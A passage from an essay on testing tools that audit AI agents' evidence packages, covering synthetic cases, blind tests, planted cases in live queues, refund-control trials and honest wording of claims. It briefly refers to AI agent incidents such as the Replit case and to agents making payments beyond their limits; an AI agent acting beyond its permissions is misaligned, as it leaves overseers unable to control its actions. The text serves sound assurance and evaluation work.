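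It is less clear whether the evidence inside companies has the same gap. Replit may well hold a record of the agent's permissions that it never published. The three accounts come from a company's response, a curated incident database and an anonymous forum post, yet they have identical scores on every property, which suggests that the score mostly reflects what public accounts tend to leave out. The incidents also get full credit for the agent's reasoning, although the accounts lack most of the information meant to stand in for it. Without that credit they would score 42.9%. Incidents become public because they are dramatic, so these would not include a wrong payment that nobody noticed.

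### Checking whether the cases look real

Many developers judge synthetic data by looking at some of it. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who develop generative AI and 10 experts on its responsible use, all in the United States, between May and August 2024. The developers described validation as subjective and relied mostly on "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". This catches some errors. One developer wanted responses that reflected a range of stereotypes and found that they were all about tacos, because a single example had overridden the other instructions. But the developers said that it was hard to stay consistent when different people did the checking, and that they neglected validation when facing deadlines. One team sorted its data by the generating model's confidence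 in its own output, which the interviewee recognised as circular.

A few interviewees ran small studies with experts such as doctors. The interviews are over two years old and concern data for training and testing AI models, so they don't show how designers of evidence packages work. But those designers face the same difficulty, since it is hard to say what a good synthetic record looks like without real ones for comparison.

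Expert ratings, such as the plausibility scores for the AIReg-Bench documents, are a more systematic check, but experts who rate one document at a time can miss that the whole set is too tidy. Designers could also ask auditors how often they have seen each planted defect in their own work. The answers would roughly show which defects are common and which auditors rarely or never see.

In a blind test, experts sort a shuffled mix of real and synthetic packages. If they can't tell them apart, they will get about half right. The test needs real packages, but these don't have to be labeled as defective or not. It also has to be fairly large. If the experts sort 50 of 100 packages correctly, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 40% to 60%, so they may still have some ability to spot the synthetic ones.

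A company would first remove its customers' names from the real packages, and the replacements might reveal which packages are real, so the designer should process the synthetic packages in the same way. Experts can also miss a pattern that software would find, such as an empty "Limit:" label in every defective case. A designer could therefore have a program try the same task, much as Dai and colleagues used a language model to check whether their altered logs were conspicuous.

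Even if nobody can tell the synthetic packages from the real ones, that result applies only to the kinds of package tested. A random sample of real packages will contain few defective ones, so the test can support the realism of the intact baseline but provides little evidence about the realism of the planted defects. It also doesn't show that a tool will perform equally well on synthetic and real packages.

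Designers without real packages can hold back one record format for testing. For example, they can develop and adjust the tool on seven of the eight formats in DEMM-Bench, then score it once on the eighth. A sharp drop would show that the tool had learned the formats it was tuned on. A steady score is weaker evidence that the tool generalizes, because the same designer planted the same defects in all eight formats. Sample logs from a platform the designer did not help build would make a better test. Either way, if developers adjust the tool after seeing the result, they need new held-back data for the next test.

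### Planting cases in a live process

A company can't falsify a client's file to test a tool, but it can add a fictional package to the queue. Veldmar could add an invented claim with an expired delegation to the day's real claims and see whether anyone catches it. The package would pass through the insurer's software and adapters, and the tool would have to find it among genuine records. Veldmar would have to make sure it paid nothing on the claim and didn't leave it in its accounts.

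*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for how much a company may conclude from such a trial when deciding whether to expand an AI system beyond its pilot. The main example is a refund process in which reviewers should stop unsafe refunds before the money is sent. Reviewing refunds differs from reading an evidence package, but the statistical problem is the same.

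The company plants unsafe refunds and counts how many the reviewers stop. It then credits the reviewers with a detection rate:

```
credited rate = min(design rate, lower bound from the trial) x transfer ratio
```

The design rate is the catch rate the company planned for. The lower bound is again the exact 95% confidence bound, which is 95% when reviewers catch 59 out of 59. If the company designed the process to catch 85%, it may credit only 85%, even after a perfect trial. If reviewers catch none of the 59, the control fails regardless of the design rate.

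The transfer ratio is 1 if the trial covered the company's proposed scope, including volume, transaction limits and the amount of human review. In Srivastava's example, the pilot handles 300 refunds a day and the company wants to handle 1,644. Its reviewers can check 600 a day and catch 85% of the unsafe refunds they check. They can check every refund during the pilot, but after the expansion they would check about 36% and catch only 31% of all unsafe refunds.

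The company accepts expected losses of up to $300,000 a year, and assumes that 1% of refunds are unsafe and that each unsafe one costs $200. At the pilot's volume, the expected loss with no reviewers is $219,000, which is within the limit. At the proposed volume, the reviewers would have to stop 75% of unsafe refunds. A result of 59 out of 59 during the pilot would therefore be very weak evidence about the expansion, and the framework returns "insufficient". The company can repeat the trial at the higher volume, or state and justify a ratio for how much detection falls. With a ratio of 0.85, a detection rate of 85% in the pilot would count as 72% at the higher volume.

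The people who read a tool's alarms might run out of time, even though the tool itself doesn't. A tool with a false alarm rate of 5% would raise about 15 false alarms a day if it checked 300 sound packages daily, and about 82 if it checked 1,644. A trial should therefore count a planted defect as caught only if someone acted on the alarm.

Under Srivastava's sensible rule for such chains, a company must either test the whole chain or measure the second check only on what the first one missed. Suppose a tool and an auditor each catch 80% of planted defects when tested separately. Together they would catch 96% if their errors were unrelated, but only 80% if they both missed the same difficult 20%.

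The check doesn't test two of its inputs, the share of refunds that are unsafe and the loss from each unsafe refund that gets through. Doubling either doubles the expected loss. In the example, one control's expected loss is 11% over the limit if each missed refund loses $200, but within the limit if each loses $100. Planted attempts can't supply these numbers. They also can't show whether they resemble real attempts, how often the control blocks legitimate refunds, or how people change their behaviour to get around it.

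Real traffic can answer some of these questions, but slowly. If 1% of refunds are unsafe, a company needs 7,211 refunds for a 95% chance that at least 59 are unsafe, and someone still has to identify them. For an evidence checker, experts could read every package the tool flagged and a random sample of those it cleared. If they found no defects in 299 cleared packages, then probably fewer than 1% of all cleared packages contain a defect that an expert can see.

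The study tested these rules only on synthetic scenarios, not at any company. Srivastava reports that an independent review of an earlier version of his software found three ways to win approval without proper evidence. In one, a control that had caught none of 59 attempts still passed. He has closed these gaps and says the thresholds need validation in the field.

### Trying a method on real systems

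An outside review of a real system can find problems that a synthetic package wouldn't contain. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process in which human assessors interview people in each role, collect data, code and documentation, and grade every stage of the system's life against a table of good practice. The researchers tried it on a tool for tagging a private firm's business documents and one for helping a public agency allocate housing assistance. The firm had shelved the tagging tool without deploying it, and the housing tool was still in testing.

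The interviews revealed the kind of unwritten context that synthetic cases lack. One employee described the tagging project as "building something that no one was asking for", and another said that leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The housing tool had passed through three development teams, so some knowledge of the early decisions was lost. One user said there was no way to find out how the tool affected the people it was meant to help.

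But Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They tried the part of the process that relies on what people say, but not the part that examines an evidence package. Their scheme gives its lowest grade to reviews with inadequate access, which arguably describes both trials. They also used interviews about the tagging tool to design the table of good practice and then applied the table to the same tool, so the housing trial is the fairer test. Since nobody knew beforehand what was wrong with either system, the trials can't show how many problems the assessors missed.

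The researchers call their evidence exploratory and acknowledge most of these limits. They also interviewed six experts in assurance and governance, one of whom could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. If that is typical, the companies that volunteer may be better run than most, and a tool tested on their records might do worse on other companies' records.

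Researchers could learn more from a pilot of an assurance tool by running it in shadow mode, in which the tool reads live packages and nobody acts on its verdicts. Auditors would do their usual work, and researchers would compare the auditors' verdicts with the tool's and ask an expert to settle each disagreement. Adding planted packages would also give the researchers some cases with known answers. Shadow mode can't show how staff respond to the tool's alarms, and a defect that both the tool and the auditors miss would stay hidden unless someone had planted it.

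### Wording the claim

In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) study how to verify bias in AI systems. They distinguish internal validity, the degree to which a result comes from the intended cause, from external validity, the degree to which it holds in other settings. The distinction also suits assurance tools, where a matched pair of synthetic packages has strong internal validity but little external validity. Maghool and Ceravolo also arrange verification methods in a hierarchy of evidence, from basic metrics to continuous monitoring of systems in use.

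*SEAL-DT*, the security framework for digital twins, labels this kind of progress by classing a scenario as planned, formalised, executable, internally validated, externally calibrated or deployed. The labels are useful, but "deployed" shows only that someone uses a system, since a company could deploy a tool that nobody had calibrated.

The framework also treats a scenario package as complete only when a reviewer can trace a reported result back to the assumptions, configuration, random seed, evidence and tests. One successful run of the simulator is not enough. In one scenario, a simulated vehicle sends a forged request to a traffic controller. The developers may claim that the controls blocked the request in that run and that visible evidence supports this, but not that the controls would protect a real junction, or that they detected the request if the record of it went missing.

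*SEAL-DT* also gives each assumption an owner and a source that could later replace it. The designer of the Veldmar cases could do the same. For example, the bank's list of outgoing payments could replace the assumption that the agent took no action outside its log. If an insurer agreed to a trial, the designer would know which records to ask for.

Suppose that a developer tests a tool on 59 fictional Veldmar packages in which the agent's limit is missing, each written from its own template, and on 60 intact ones. The tool rejects all 59 defective packages and wrongly rejects 3 of the intact ones. A justified claim might read:

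> Version 2.1 detected a missing payment limit in 59 of 59 fictional insurance packages and raised false alarms on 3 of 60 intact ones. If the cases are independent, we can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of such gaps in similar packages. The developer wrote both the tool and the cases, and has not tested the tool on real claims.

An inflated claim from the same result might read:

> Our tool catches 95% of unauthorised payments by AI agents.

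The inflated version extends the result from one defect to all unauthorised payments, and from fictional packages to real ones. A missing limit doesn't show that a payment was unauthorised. The claim also leaves out false alarms. If 1% of an insurer's packages lacked a limit and the tool performed as it did in the test, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

If Veldmar later planted 59 such packages in its live queue at normal volume, and the tool and the auditors together caught them all, the developer could make a stronger claim. The claim would name the insurer, the date, the volume and the version of the tool, and it would still cover only missing limits. Under Srivastava's rules, a control test gets no credit once it is more than 180 days old, so the claim would also expire.
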